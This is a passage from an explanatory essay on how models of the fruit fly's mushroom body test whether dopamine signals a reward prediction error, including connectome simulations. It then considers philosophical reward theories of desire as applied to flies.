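To compare the models with flies, Bennett and colleagues convert predictions into choices. For two odours, the probability of choosing A is

p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

where β sets how strongly a difference in prediction affects the choice. If β is 2, V_A is 0.657 and V_B is 0, the model chooses A about 79% of the time. A group of such flies would score 0.58 in the T-maze.

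Bennett and colleagues then collected 439 results from 14 published studies of flies that had been trained on an odour with reward, punishment or neither. In 204 of these results, the experimenters had silenced or activated one kind of dopamine or output neuron during training, testing or both. Averaging similar results within each study left 92 measurements of how much an intervention changed the flies' choices. The correlation between these changes and the model's was 0.68 for the first version and 0.65 for the second.

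The models therefore account for a little under half of the variation. This is a respectable fit for models with two compartments and a few parameters, especially as Bennett and colleagues had to read the scores off published graphs and assume 50 flies per experiment. But it is weak evidence that dopamine carries a prediction error, because much of the fit could come from features that simpler models share, such as reward neurons that weaken the input to avoidance neurons. Bennett and colleagues did not run the same comparison on a model in which dopamine signals only the reward.

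The two versions also fit the data almost equally well. They differ most when the approach neuron is silent during reward training but active in the test. This greatly reduces attraction to the trained odour in the first version but has little effect in the second or in real flies.

### Why a learner that uses prediction errors might not show blocking

The Rescorla–Wagner model predicts blocking only if the brain's response to a mixture is the sum of its responses to the parts. Kenyon cell responses don't add up this way, because inhibition across the population means that adding odour B can silence some of the cells that respond to odour A and let others fire instead.

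Suppose a fly has learned to expect a reward of 1 from odour A, and each of A's ten Kenyon cells contributes 0.1 to this prediction. If a mixture of A and a new odour B activates these ten cells and B's usual ten, the prediction is already 1. There is no error when the reward arrives, so the fly learns nothing about B.

Now suppose that the mixture silences eight of A's cells and two of B's, and activates ten others. Only two of the trained cells fire, so the prediction is 0.2 and the error is 0.8. If the 20 active cells share the correction equally, each eventually adds 0.04 to the prediction. When the fly later smells B alone, eight of its ten cells have been trained in the mixture, so the prediction is 0.32. Without the earlier training with A, the error would have started at 1, each cell would have added 0.05, and the prediction for B would have been 0.40. Training with A has therefore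 reduced learning about B by only a fifth, even though the fly learns entirely from prediction errors.

In their simulations, Bennett and colleagues varied how much the mixture altered the response to each odour, and blocking ranged from complete to absent. They also found that false blocking can occur if the mixture activates none of the cells that B activates alone. The fly then learns only through cells that don't respond to B alone, so it seems to have learned nothing about B. A control group trained only on the mixture would reveal the problem, because it would not respond to B either.

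The account predicts stronger blocking between cues that activate separate sets of Kenyon cells, which fits the cricket experiments that found blocking between a visual pattern and an odour. In flies, researchers could image the Kenyon cells' responses to pairs of odours, presenting each odour alone and then the mixture, and choose pairs that differ in how much the odours alter each other's responses. If flies learn from prediction errors, blocking should be strongest for the pairs whose mixture response is closest to the sum of the responses to the two odours alone.

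### A model of extinction and learning in one trial

Springer and Nawrot (2021), in *A Mechanistic Model for Reward Prediction and Extinction Learning*, stay closer to the fly's anatomy. Their model has 2,000 Kenyon cells, of which the 100 most active respond to a given odour. It also has four output units, each representing a known output neuron or group of neurons. Two of these units favour approach and two favour avoidance. One PAM neuron signals reward and one PPL1 neuron signals punishment.

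The PAM neuron receives input from sugar and from the γ5β′2a avoidance neuron. Its response rises very steeply once the total input passes a threshold. Sugar alone provides an input of 0.3 and produces an output of only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the avoidance neuron adds another 0.3 on the first trial, the output rises to 0.90. This large output weakens the odour's input to the avoidance neuron, which then contributes little on the second trial, so the response to sugar falls sharply.

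The model therefore does most of its learning in the first pairing and improves slowly over about ten more. Flies can also form a memory after one trial. After a single pairing of an odour with sugar, 40 to 60% of honeybees extend the proboscis to the odour.

In the model, leaving out the sugar creates a second memory, as it did in the flies that Felsenberg and colleagues studied. Reward training weakens an avoidance neuron that normally inhibits a group of approach neurons. Those approach neurons then respond more to the odour and excite the PPL1 neuron, whose dopamine weakens the odour's input to both kinds of approach neuron. The first memory is unchanged. Extinction of a punishment memory works the same way with the roles reversed.

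Springer and Nawrot compared the model's scores with those of real flies:

| | Model | Flies |
|---|---|---|
| After reward training | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| After extinction of the reward memory | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| After shock training | −0.29 | −0.39 |
| After extinction of the shock memory | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The model does worst at reproducing the extinction of reward memory, which was almost complete in flies. Adjusting the reward and punishment pathways separately improved the match, but the model still kept some of its attraction to the odour. Springer and Nawrot conclude that the model circuit lacks at least one mechanism that makes the two pathways differ.

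The model reproduced several silencing experiments, including those of Felsenberg and colleagues on the extinction of shock memories. It also suggests that blocking Kenyon cells in an older experiment did not prevent extinction because too few of them were blocked. The researchers had inferred that extinction doesn't need these cells, but the genetic lines they used covered fewer than half of them. In the model, blocking half of the Kenyon cells had no effect, while blocking all of them prevented extinction.

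"Prediction error" has a weaker meaning here than in Bennett and colleagues' model. The dopamine signal shrinks as learning proceeds but never reaches zero, and the synapses can only weaken. Learning therefore slows without settling at a prediction that equals the reward. Because a drop in the PAM neuron's activity can't restore the synapses that the neuron has weakened, many rounds of training and extinction would leave the odour with almost no influence on any output neuron.

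### A spiking model of the larva

The models described so far update once per trial. Jürgensen, Sakagiannis and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error drives associative learning and conditioned behavior*, simulated individual spikes in continuous time. Their model covers one hemisphere of the larval brain, with 21 types of smell receptor, 72 mature Kenyon cells, two output neurons and two dopamine neurons. As in Bennett and colleagues' second version, each dopamine neuron receives both excitation and inhibition from the output neurons.

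In the model, each spike in a Kenyon cell leaves a mark on its synapses, called an *eligibility trace*, which fades. If a dopamine neuron fires before the mark has gone, the synapse weakens in proportion to what remains. This lets the model link an odour to a later reward without temporal-difference learning. It learned best when the reward began 10 to 30 seconds after the odour, and it did not learn when the delay was long. Larvae seem to tolerate slightly longer delays.

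A second process pushes each synapse back towards its original strength whenever the output neuron fires. Smelling the odour without reward therefore erases the memory instead of creating an opposing one. Because the process isn't specific to the trained odour, the model predicts that learning about odour B will weaken a larva's earlier memory of odour A.

With feedback from the output neurons, the model's preference for the odour levelled off during training, at a higher level when the reward was stronger. Without this feedback, the preference climbed steeply until the avoidance neuron stopped firing. Researchers could test this prediction by blocking the same feedback in larvae.

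Jürgensen and colleagues also used the output neurons' activity to steer simulated larvae around a virtual dish, and compared their positions with those of real animals. In the real experiment, larvae that received an odour together with sugar strongly preferred the odour even after brief training, and longer training made no difference. Larvae that received the odour and sugar separately also began with a strong preference, but it declined over roughly the first two and a half minutes.

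At first the model did not behave this way. Pairing increased its preference over time, and unpaired training had almost no effect. The model matched the larvae only after ten minutes of earlier training with the odour and reward together. This earlier training was meant to represent a preference that larvae have before the experiment, and untrained larvae do like many odours. Unpaired training then violates an existing expectation of reward, which produces a negative prediction error. But as Jürgensen and colleagues acknowledge, larvae might instead lose interest in an odour through repetition, so the match doesn't establish that prediction errors caused the decline.

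The model accounts for fewer learning effects than the theory it is based on. It can't produce second-order conditioning, and Jürgensen and colleagues did not test it for blocking.

### What recordings have found so far

All three models predict that a dopamine neuron's response to a reinforcer, such as sugar or shock, will shrink as an odour comes to predict it. In the most direct test, Dylla, Raiser and colleagues (2017) recorded dopamine neurons throughout training and found evidence against this prediction (*Trace Conditioning in Drosophila Induces Associative Plasticity in Mushroom Body Kenyon Cells*). The neurons responded to the reinforcer equally whether or not it closely followed the odour, and their activity didn't change when the reinforcer was left out after training. The researchers concluded that this population does not signal a prediction error for the reinforcer.

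Bennett and colleagues find the result less conclusive. Responses declined in both groups, and flies in the unpaired group received the odour and the reinforcer 90 seconds apart, which may not have been long enough to prevent all learning in the dopamine neurons. The neurons' responses to the odour also grew with training in eight of the nine compartments recorded. Bennett and colleagues' own model predicts the opposite, but the temporal-difference rule predicts an increase, because an unexpected odour that signals a coming shock itself produces a prediction error.

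Choi, Srinivasan and Grover (2026) report the clearest positive result in *Multi-timescale learning signals in Drosophila dopaminergic neurons*. They recorded neurons of the PPM3 cluster while flies learned to associate a cue with punishment. The neurons' response moved from the punishment to the cue. It fell when an expected punishment was missing and rose when the punishment was stronger than expected. If there was a gap between cue and punishment, the neurons also developed activity that tracked when the punishment was due.

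These are the signs of a temporal-difference error, and a model that treats each trial as a single moment can't produce the last of them. But the models describe the PAM and PPL1 clusters, not PPM3. The finding therefore shows that some of the fly's dopamine neurons respond to violated expectations, but not that the mushroom body's teaching signal does. The PPM3 neurons also changed their activity more slowly as the flies learned, so they don't carry a pure error signal.

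*Dopamine-mediated interactions between short- and long-term memory dynamics* reports results that better match the second version of Bennett and colleagues' model, which needs punishment neurons to be sensitive to reward as well. In electrical recordings from more than 500 flies, PPL1 neurons responded to punishment, reward and odours, sometimes increasing their activity and sometimes decreasing it, and their responses reflected both innate and learned valence. However, a neuron that signals how good an odour is could show the same pattern without comparing anything with an expectation.

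The second version also predicts that training will change the inputs to approach and avoidance neurons together. Separate studies have found each change after reward training, but Bennett and colleagues knew of none that had observed both at once. Some of the apparent strengthening after shock training comes from a loss of inhibition between output neurons, so researchers would have to measure the input from Kenyon cells separately. The distinctive test of the first version is a very large reward, which should keep the reward neuron's activity above its baseline after any amount of training, unless the limit adapts to the size of the reward.

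Flies could learn from prediction errors even if their dopamine neurons do not signal them. *Predictive olfactory learning in Drosophila* describes a model in which dopamine sets a target for the output neuron's activity, and the synapses change according to the difference between that target and the actual activity. The dopamine neurons could then respond as strongly to the hundredth shock as to the first. Dylla and colleagues' recordings fit this model better than the models in which dopamine carries the error.

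Averaging across neurons may also hide an error signal. Terao and colleagues propose that, after training, a cue inhibits one type of octopamine or dopamine neuron in the cricket and excites another, and that only the first type carries the error. If flies also have both types, a recording that combines them could show little change.

Work in mice suggests a more direct test. Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, followed an odour with light that activated dopamine axons, and measured the dopamine released. Over training, the odour began to trigger dopamine release, the response to the light shrank, and dopamine dipped when the light did not come on. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that the finding strengthens the standard prediction-error theory in mammals, which had come under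 scrutiny.

The equivalent experiment in flies would pair an odour with a fixed pulse of light to the PAM neurons and record their activity on every trial. In Bennett and colleagues' model, the light adds a constant amount to the neurons' activity, so feedback from the output neurons should gradually offset it. Rajagopalan and colleagues' flies, which learned poorly from PAM activation, behaved as if the feedback had subtracted nothing. Strong light might overwhelm the feedback, so the experiment would need pulses that activate the neurons no more strongly than real sugar does.

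## Models without a built-in prediction error, and whole-brain simulations

Researchers who model dopamine as a prediction error start from a theory of learning and look for wiring that could carry it out. Two other models are based on the circuit itself, with no prior assumption about what the dopamine neurons signal. In October and November 2026, researchers also reported adding learning to simulations of the fly's whole brain, in which odour signals travel through the mapped wiring to the Kenyon cells instead of being supplied to them directly.

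### The incentive circuit

Gkanias, McCurdy and colleagues (2022), in *An incentive circuit for memory dynamics in the mushroom body*, joined several small circuits that other researchers had found in flies into a model with six dopamine neurons and six output neurons. Half of the output neurons drive approach and half drive avoidance. The learning rule is

ΔW = δ × (k + W − 1)

Here W, which rests at 1, is the strength of the synapse from a Kenyon cell to an output neuron, and k is the Kenyon cell's activity. The dopamine term, δ, is negative or positive depending on which dopamine neurons are active.

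Suppose δ is −0.5 whenever a shock arrives. If the odour makes a Kenyon cell fire (k = 1), the first pairing weakens its synapse from 1 to 0.5, and the second weakens it to 0.25. If a shock then comes without the odour (k = 0), the change is −0.5 × (0.25 − 1), or about +0.38, and the synapse recovers to about 0.63. A positive δ instead strengthens the synapses of active cells by a larger amount each time and pushes those of silent cells further from 1.

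This differs from an error rule in two ways. Dopamine changes the synapses of silent Kenyon cells as well as active ones, and no synapses change without dopamine. An error rule that compares the output neuron's activity with the reinforcement would change the synapses of active cells even when no dopamine arrived, because a missing reinforcer is an error.

The circuit moves a memory of shock between compartments in several steps:

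1. Shock activates a dopamine neuron in the γ1 compartment, which weakens the odour's input to an approach neuron there. As in extinction, this frees the γ5β′2a avoidance neuron from inhibition.
2. The γ5β′2a neuron excites a second dopamine neuron, which strengthens the odour's input to another avoidance neuron, in α′1.
3. The α′1 neuron excites the same dopamine neuron in return. This positive feedback lets the memory keep growing whenever the fly smells the odour, even without shock.
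4. The α′1 neuron also excites a third dopamine neuron, which weakens the odour's input to γ5β′2a and so clears the short-term memory.

A mirror-image set of neurons does the same for reward. The third dopamine neuron also weakens the opposing long-term memory, so a lasting change in what follows an odour can eventually overturn an old memory. When Gkanias and colleagues let 100 simulated flies explore an arena ten times, the short-term neurons mattered most in about the first five rounds, and then the long-term neurons gradually took over.

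In the model, learning weakens the approach neuron that normally inhibits the γ1 dopamine neuron, so the dopamine neuron responds more to shock. If it signalled a prediction error, its response would shrink instead. In the recordings that Gkanias and colleagues used, the response fell slightly, which they attribute to the fly's senses adapting to shock. Adaptation is plausible, because the decline seems to have continued after the shock moved to a different odour, when a prediction error should have rebounded. The recordings also didn't show the steady growth that the model predicts in the α′1 neuron's response. Gkanias and colleagues suggest that each fly's earlier experience hides this growth, but that explanation would fit almost any recording from this neuron.

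The model's predictions correlated at 0.76 with the flies' behaviour on the 92 measurements Bennett's team had compiled. It therefore accounts for about 58% of the variation, against a little under half for the error models. But it has more neurons to match to each experiment, and Gkanias and colleagues adjusted the strengths of its connections by hand. The evidence for some connections is only anatomical, and one real dopamine neuron has to fill two of the six roles, which assumes that its branches act separately.

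Gkanias and colleagues also replaced their rule with a prediction-error rule, and the correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.58. This is better evidence that the circuit needs its own rule than that flies don't use prediction errors, because the feedback in this circuit mostly reinforces learning, whereas an error model needs feedback that limits it. One of the paper's reviewers objected that the new rule was itself a kind of prediction error, because the dopamine neurons add together the reinforcement and the feedback from output neurons. Gkanias and colleagues replied that most of this feedback adds to the reinforcement instead of being subtracted from it. The reviewer later said the remaining disagreement was mainly about naming, and also thought it a stretch to call the comparison rule a reward prediction error.

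The incentive circuit should not produce blocking, because an odour that already predicts shock does nothing to cancel the shock's effect on a second odour. It can produce second-order conditioning, because a trained odour activates dopamine neurons through the long-term loop. In the model, the second memory could form within that loop, but the second-order memory that Yamada and colleagues traced in flies formed largely in other compartments.

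Gkanias and colleagues propose a direct test to distinguish the two kinds of feedback. An experimenter would activate a long-term output neuron each time the fly smelled an odour, without any reward or punishment. The neuron's response to the odour should grow if the feedback is positive and shrink if the circuit computes a prediction error.

### A network trained to learn

In *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021) let training determine how the output neurons influence the dopamine neurons, rather than setting it in advance. Their network has 200 Kenyon cells, 20 output neurons, 20 dopamine neurons and 60 other neurons that carry feedback and outside signals. In the first of two phases, which represents evolution and development, a computer adjusted the connections among the last three groups over thousands of rounds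 until the network performed well on a set of learning tasks. In the second, they fixed those connections and gave the network new odours, which it could learn about only through dopamine's effect on the Kenyon cells' synapses.

The synaptic rule follows the timing that Handler measured:

rate of change of w = (d̄ × k) − (k̄ × d)

Here k and d are the current activity of the Kenyon cell and the dopamine neuron, and k̄ and d̄ are fading traces of their recent activity. If the dopamine neuron fires just after the Kenyon cell, the second term is larger and the synapse weakens. The synapse strengthens if the dopamine neuron fires first.

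The network could learn that an odour goes with reward without feedback, but it needed feedback for extinction and second-order conditioning, where earlier learning has to guide new learning. Networks with feedback could also reverse an association between two odours, although they had not been trained on that task.

The dopamine neurons came to form two broad groups, one for reward and one for punishment, but their responses varied within each group. Some neurons became less active when an expected reward did not arrive, as a prediction error requires. Others only increased their activity, either for one kind of reinforcement or for the absence of the opposite kind. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar then found the pattern that explained most of the variation across all 20 neurons. This pattern followed the value of the reinforcement and of the odour that predicted it, and it quickly changed sign when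 the reinforcement was missing. The population as a whole had therefore come to carry a prediction error, although the model was not required to produce one and many single neurons did not carry it.

That result depends on the tasks. Extinction requires the network to lower its estimate when an expected reward is missing, so it needs a signal for the omission. When Jiang and Litwin-Kumar also trained networks to report whether an odour was new, the strongest shared pattern in the dopamine neurons became a response to novelty. In networks trained to find the source of a rewarded odour, the activity of many dopamine neurons varied with both movement and reward. These networks reproduce the diversity recorded in flies without the vector account's assumption that each neuron signals its own error.

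In the navigation task, switching off learning while the simulated fly searched for the odour made it less accurate. But networks that never had learning during the search performed about as well as those that did, so this result does not show that a fly needs it. The model also doesn't predict what any particular dopamine neuron in the fly should signal, because its neurons don't correspond to particular cells. Its testable prediction is that recordings of many dopamine neurons during extinction should show a prediction error as a dominant shared pattern, even if few neurons show one alone.

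### Is prediction error the right lens?

Webb, who also helped develop the incentive circuit, draws from such models the general warning that reading the mushroom body through an existing theory such as prediction error "might distort our perspective". In her account of 25 years of modelling, the first bee models used prediction error. Later modellers mostly treated the mushroom body as a device for sorting odours into classes, and used rules that strengthened synapses between cells that fired together. Modellers returned to prediction error after anatomists found extensive feedback to the dopamine neurons, which seemed to be what the theory needed.

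The incentive circuit and a third model both show that the feedback can be interpreted in other ways. Webb reports that Eschbach's team based the third model on the larva's wiring map and tuned it to perform several learning tasks, and that the activity of only some of its dopamine neurons came to resemble prediction errors. A researcher who expects an error signal may treat the other neurons as noise, or overlook changes at the synapses of silent Kenyon cells because those changes have no role in the theory.

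There are still good reasons to keep the prediction-error theory. It explains why learning should stop at the right value, whereas positive feedback needs an opposing memory to limit it. It also makes risky predictions, such as a dip in activity when an expected reward is missing. The best behavioural evidence in flies comes from how they match their choices to reward rates, and it favours a rule that includes expected reward. Neither Gkanias and colleagues nor Jiang and Litwin-Kumar tested their models on that task. Gkanias and colleagues accept that their rule would behave like an error rule in a circuit with the right feedback. The claim that every dopamine neuron in the mushroom body carries the error is more doubtful.

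### Adding learning to the whole wiring map

All of these models supply the Kenyon cells with artificial odour patterns, so they can't show whether the fly's real wiring, starting from the smell receptors, delivers signals that the mushroom body can learn from. Asis (2026) tested this in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, using a simulation of 139,248 neurons. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. Earlier versions kept every synapse fixed, but Asis allowed 18,674 connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons to change.

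Asis simulated an odour as a 300-millisecond burst of activity in one class of smell receptor neuron. The simulation has no sensors for pain, so Asis delivered punishment by making the 12 PPL1 dopamine neurons fire. The learning rule weakened each synapse from a Kenyon cell onto an approach neuron in proportion to both the dopamine neurons' average activity and that Kenyon cell's activity. If the dopamine neurons fired at 100 Hz and the Kenyon cell at 20 Hz, one trial would remove 1% of the synapse's original strength.

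After 30 pairings, the approach neurons' average response to the punished odour had fallen from 11.3 to 0.3 Hz. Asis also measured learning as the change in the difference between the avoidance and approach neurons' responses. This change was 11.05 Hz for the punished odour, 1.43 Hz for an odour presented without punishment and 0.56 Hz for one that never appeared in training. When the rule used the activity of randomly chosen Kenyon cells instead of the correct ones, the change for the punished odour was only 0.54 Hz, so the learning depended on which cells the odour had activated.

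Asis then punished a second odour in the same simulated brain. The brain learned it 85.5% as strongly as an untrained brain did, and kept 88% of what it had learned about the first. When the learning rule depended on the timing of odour and dopamine, a simulated fly body driven by the brain slowed down after punishment and recovered after their order was reversed, four times in a row. When the rule could only weaken synapses, the body got stuck after the first cycle.

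Asis could not test reward learning because simulated sugar did not make any of the 307 PAM neurons fire. Christie's team had used the same simulation with stronger synapses and reported that about 200 of these neurons responded. When Asis repeated their procedure, at most 17 did. Asis and Christie's team may have used different settings, and the disagreement shows how much such a simulation depends on values that the wiring map does not supply.

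### A simulated fly that turns away

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used a map that includes the nerve cord and placed the network in a simulated body. Before any learning, the fly reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas, compared with 18% when each neuron's partners were shuffled. A hand-written rule, rather than the network, compared the odour on the two sides of the head to work out which way to turn. The balance between approach and avoidance neurons determined whether the fly turned towards the odour or away, and how sharply. When Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body and set this balance by hand, the fly found the odour again.

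During training, a punishment signal weakened the Kenyon cells' synapses onto output neurons in six compartments. The balance moved from 1.41 to −0.33. All 20 flies had reached the odour before training, and none did afterwards. At first, punishment without the odour had almost the same effect, so this was not true learning. About two-thirds of the Kenyon cells kept firing without an odour, so their synapses weakened anyway. Minnick and colleagues solved this by reducing the output of one class of antennal lobe neuron to 15% of its original strength. After that, no fly reached the odour after training with odour and punishment together, but all 20 still did after punishment alone.

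Asis had encountered the same problem. In both simulations, excitatory neurons in the antennal lobe made different odours produce the same response, probably because a wiring map leaves out the electrical connections that these cells partly rely on.

| | Asis | Minnick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 139,248 | 172,433 |
| Connections that could change | 18,674 | 8,377 |
| Change to the antennal lobe | Reversed the sign of 44 neurons' output | Cut 105 neurons' output to 15% |
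| Other change to the odour pathway | Made input to Kenyon cells eight times stronger | None |
| Source of punishment | PPL1 neurons made to fire | Signal imposed on the synapses |

The two studies support odour-specific learning to different degrees. In Minnick and colleagues' arena, the odour activated every smell receptor neuron, so the flies' behaviour shows that learning required an odour but can't show that it required a particular one. In separate tests outside the body, training on one odour also weakened the response to another. The response to the untrained odour weakened 13 to 28% as much as the response to the trained one when the two activated entirely different receptor classes, and about as much when they shared four of five classes. Asis tested two odours that activate mostly different Kenyon cells.

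Some of Asis's results also change with the settings. He ignored connections of fewer than five synapses. When he included them, the avoidance neurons changed as well as the approach neurons, and training on the second odour no longer weakened the first memory more than an equal period of rest did. When he strengthened the input to the Kenyon cells sixfold instead of eightfold, learning about the first odour halved and learning about the second fell to about a quarter. With either change, the simulation still learned mainly about the odour that came with punishment.

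The arrangement of the dopamine neurons seems to matter too. When Minnick and colleagues let punishment act in every compartment, the trained flies walked past the odour without turning towards it or away. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) compared the real mushroom body with altered versions under many assumptions about unmeasured properties. The real separation of reward and punishment neurons did better in 88% of the settings that allowed good learning, and no setting favoured the altered wiring.

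The fly's wiring is therefore enough for odour-specific learning once a modeller supplies the learning rule and the punishment, and corrects the odour pathway. Neither simulation tests whether dopamine carries a prediction error, because both fix the punishment signal from outside. Feedback from the output neurons therefore has little or no chance to reduce that signal as the odour comes to predict punishment. A simulation could test this by delivering the punishment to neurons upstream of the dopamine neurons and letting the mapped feedback determine how strongly the dopamine neurons respond.

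## The reward theory of desire applied to the fly

A fly learns from reward, whatever its dopamine neurons signal. Whether this learning matters for desire depends on what desire is. The most widely held theory defines desire by the actions it leads an animal to take, while a newer theory defines it by the reward learning itself.

### Desire as a disposition to act

On the *action theory*, the dispositional view introduced earlier, an animal desires something if it is disposed to act so as to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains why many philosophers want a stricter version: a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter but does not want to. One refinement requires the animal to be disposed to do whatever it believes will bring the thing about. Another defines a desire as a state whose biological function is to produce the actions that satisfy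 it.

These versions differ on what a fly desires once it has learned to associate odour A with sugar. On the simple version, the fly desires to be near A, because that is where it tends to go. On the version that requires belief, the fly desires sugar only if it believes that approaching A will lead to sugar, and devaluation experiments have not shown that flies have such beliefs. On the version based on function, the fly could desire food without believing anything, provided that learned approach behaviour evolved because it led flies to food.

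The philosopher Warren Quinn (1993) objected that a disposition to act is not enough for desire. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) retells Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across. Radioman gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it. He has only the disposition, and it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on. A fly that turned towards odour A only because training had given it that habit would be much like Radioman. Flies cannot give reasons, so for them the question is whether anything suitable underlies the disposition.

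### Desire as what drives learning

Timothy Schroeder explains desire in terms of learning in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and he developed the idea with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On their *reward theory*, to desire P intrinsically (for its own sake) is to constitute P as a reward, where P is a state of affairs such as tasting sugar. An animal constitutes P as a reward if its representations of P tend to produce a learning signal that reinforces the behaviour that led to P.

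In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back as his partner approaches, and his partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, the smile is a reward, and Juan therefore desires it or something it indicates, such as his partner's approval.

Juan has this desire even when he is asleep. A *standing* desire is a lasting way in which the reward system is organised, and an *occurrent* desire is one that is active now. Pober compares a standing desire to a light bulb that stays wired to a switch whether or not it is lit. The representation of P is the switch, and the learning signal is the light.

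Radioman lacks this organisation, so on the reward theory he has no desire to turn on radios. Aversions work the same way, through a punishment signal. In 2004 Schroeder could offer only a tentative candidate for the source of that signal in mammals, but the fly has a clearer candidate in the PPL1 cluster.

The theory seems less strange given its method. Arpaly and Schroeder look for whatever in the brain causes the actions, feelings and thoughts we associate with desire, and identify desire with that, rather than analysing the everyday meaning of the word. They think it is the reward system, and that its effects on action and feeling are typical of desire but only its role in learning is essential.

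### Received reward or expected reward

Pober accepts this method but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong part of the system. The reward system, as they describe it, continually computes the reward the animal is receiving and the reward it expects. They identify desire with states of the first computation, while Pober identifies it with states of the second.

Pober illustrates the difference with two diners. Marge expects to hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child. His mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet. On the original theory, Marge desired frog legs all along, and Homer had not desired a Milky Way since childhood. Pober thinks both conclusions are wrong, but not fatal to the theory. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that Marge desired a certain taste and did not know that frog legs had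 it.

His main argument is about timing:

1. Desires are states of the reward system, and their most typical effect is to make an animal try to get something.
2. Trying comes before getting.
3. The received-reward computation responds to a thing only once the animal has it, whereas the expected-reward computation responds as soon as a cue appears.
4. The occurrent desire that moves the animal must therefore be activity in the expected-reward computation.
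5. A standing desire is the lasting state whose activation is the occurrent desire, so it must belong to the same computation.

On the resulting theory, an animal desires P if cues it has learned to associate with P drive a learning signal. For example, a monkey desires juice if its reward system responds to a light that predicts juice.

The fly illustrates the first four steps well. There is no sugar in the T-maze during the test, so the pathway from sugar to the dopamine neurons has nothing to respond to when the fly chooses, and the choice depends on synapses that changed earlier. The fifth step is weaker, because a standing desire might affect action through learning. The sugar pathway could shape the synapses that later move the fly without being active when the fly moves. Arpaly and Schroeder can therefore accept that expectation moves the fly and still deny that expectation is the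 desire.

### What an untrained fly and a trained fly would desire

On the original theory, the part of the fly that matters for desire is the pathway from its sugar-sensing neurons to its reward neurons. This pathway is presumably inborn, since sugar works as a reward without any training. A newly emerged adult fly that has not yet eaten would therefore already desire sweet taste, as Marge already desired frog legs. Training with odour A would teach the fly where to go to satisfy this existing desire, rather than give it a new one.

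After training, odour A can act as a reward in second-order conditioning, but on Schroeder's theory the fly does not appear to desire the smell for its own sake. According to a review of his book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, an intrinsic desire must be able to keep producing reward signals without a continuing association with something else. But odour A's power to teach flies about a second odour eventually declines if its original reward no longer follows.

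On Pober's theory, the relevant parts are the synapses from Kenyon cells to output neurons and the route from the output neurons back to the dopamine neurons. The synapses alone are not enough, because the cue has to drive a learning signal as well as approach. Second-order conditioning is therefore the best evidence that a trained fly meets this condition.

The newly emerged fly is a harder case for Pober. It has learned no cues for sugar, so it would not yet desire any. Vinegar activates some reward neurons in untrained flies, and evolution may have made it a cue for food. But Pober defines cues as conditioned stimuli, which an animal learns, so an inborn cue does not clearly count. Lewis also found no sign that the dopamine released by vinegar taught flies anything about carbon dioxide, so it may not be a learning signal in this case. A single meal might be enough for the fly to desire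 sugar, because sugar on its feet could come to predict swallowing it, much as Pober suggests that the monkeys' first sight of juice already predicted drinking it.

The two theories also differ on forgetting. Flies that keep walking after training may forget an odour sooner. On Pober's theory, a fly whose only cue for sugar was A would lose its desire for sugar if it walked enough after training. On the original theory it would lose only its knowledge of where to find sugar, which seems the more natural description.

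Pober's theory also requires the brain to contain a real association between the cue and P, and flies may not meet this requirement. If training leaves the fly with only a stored value for A, the fly expects reward but not sugar, and its expectation gives the desire no object. Larvae that distinguish memories of fructose from memories of aspartic acid probably remember enough about which reward they received to meet the requirement. There is less evidence for adult flies, though Warnecke's sucrose experiments suggest the same.

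### Neurons that repel now and attract later

Both theories have trouble with the experiments of Lozada-Perdomo and colleagues, in which activating most of the PAM neurons drove flies away at the time, but the flies were later attracted to an odour that had accompanied the activation. On the simple action theory, the flies first had an aversion and then a desire. The reward theories can't describe the experiment so easily. The light activated the dopamine neurons directly, so the flies did not need to represent anything as a reward, and there is no obvious P for them to desire.

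Suppose that a very rich food activated the same neurons just as strongly. A fly would flee whenever it tasted the food, but the food's smell would later draw it back. Both theories imply that the fly desires the food, even though it flees each time it gets it. The original theory implies this because tasting the food drives the signal that reinforces approach, and Pober's theory does so because the smell predicts that signal.

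Homer's disappointment differs from the fly's case because his first bite produces a negative learning signal, so he should want the next Milky Way less. The fly's signal is positive, so each unpleasant encounter would strengthen the attraction. On either theory, the fly would not be making a mistake that learning could correct.

Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that desire is only contingently connected to action, and that one signal can have two effects. But they picked out the reward system because it causes what we associate with desire, and a signal that regularly drove animals away from its source would fit that description badly.

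Such a food may not exist. The repulsion appeared only when light activated most of the reward neurons together, and even that result is disputed. The case shows that learning can occur without immediate attraction under artificial stimulation, but not that this happens when a fly eats.

Arpaly and Schroeder argue that drugs inflate expected reward, so an addict's motivation is stronger than the addict's desire for the drug. By the same reasoning, the persistence of the flies that endured shocks to reach a light-paired odour would make any desire they had look stronger than it was. On Pober's theory, the inflated expectation is the desire, provided that it has an object. The review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions the argument about addiction, suggesting that cravings may simply reveal how strong an addict's desires are.

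### Does the fly represent sugar?

The reward theory requires a representation of P, not just a chemical that triggers dopamine. According to Pober, Schroeder allows this representation to take any perceptual or cognitive format, so a fly needs no concept of sugar. But Schroeder also holds that a system represents the world only if it can misrepresent it.

The fly's sugar-sensing neurons can arguably misrepresent. When Rajagopalan and colleagues activated them with light, flies learned as though they had tasted sugar, although there was none. If these neurons evolved because their response to sugar helped flies to feed, their function is to indicate sugar, and in the experiment they indicated it falsely. A sceptic can object that this standard makes representation very easy to achieve, since any sensor with a function could fire at the wrong time. The objection is fair, but it applies more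 to the theory of representation than to the theory of desire.

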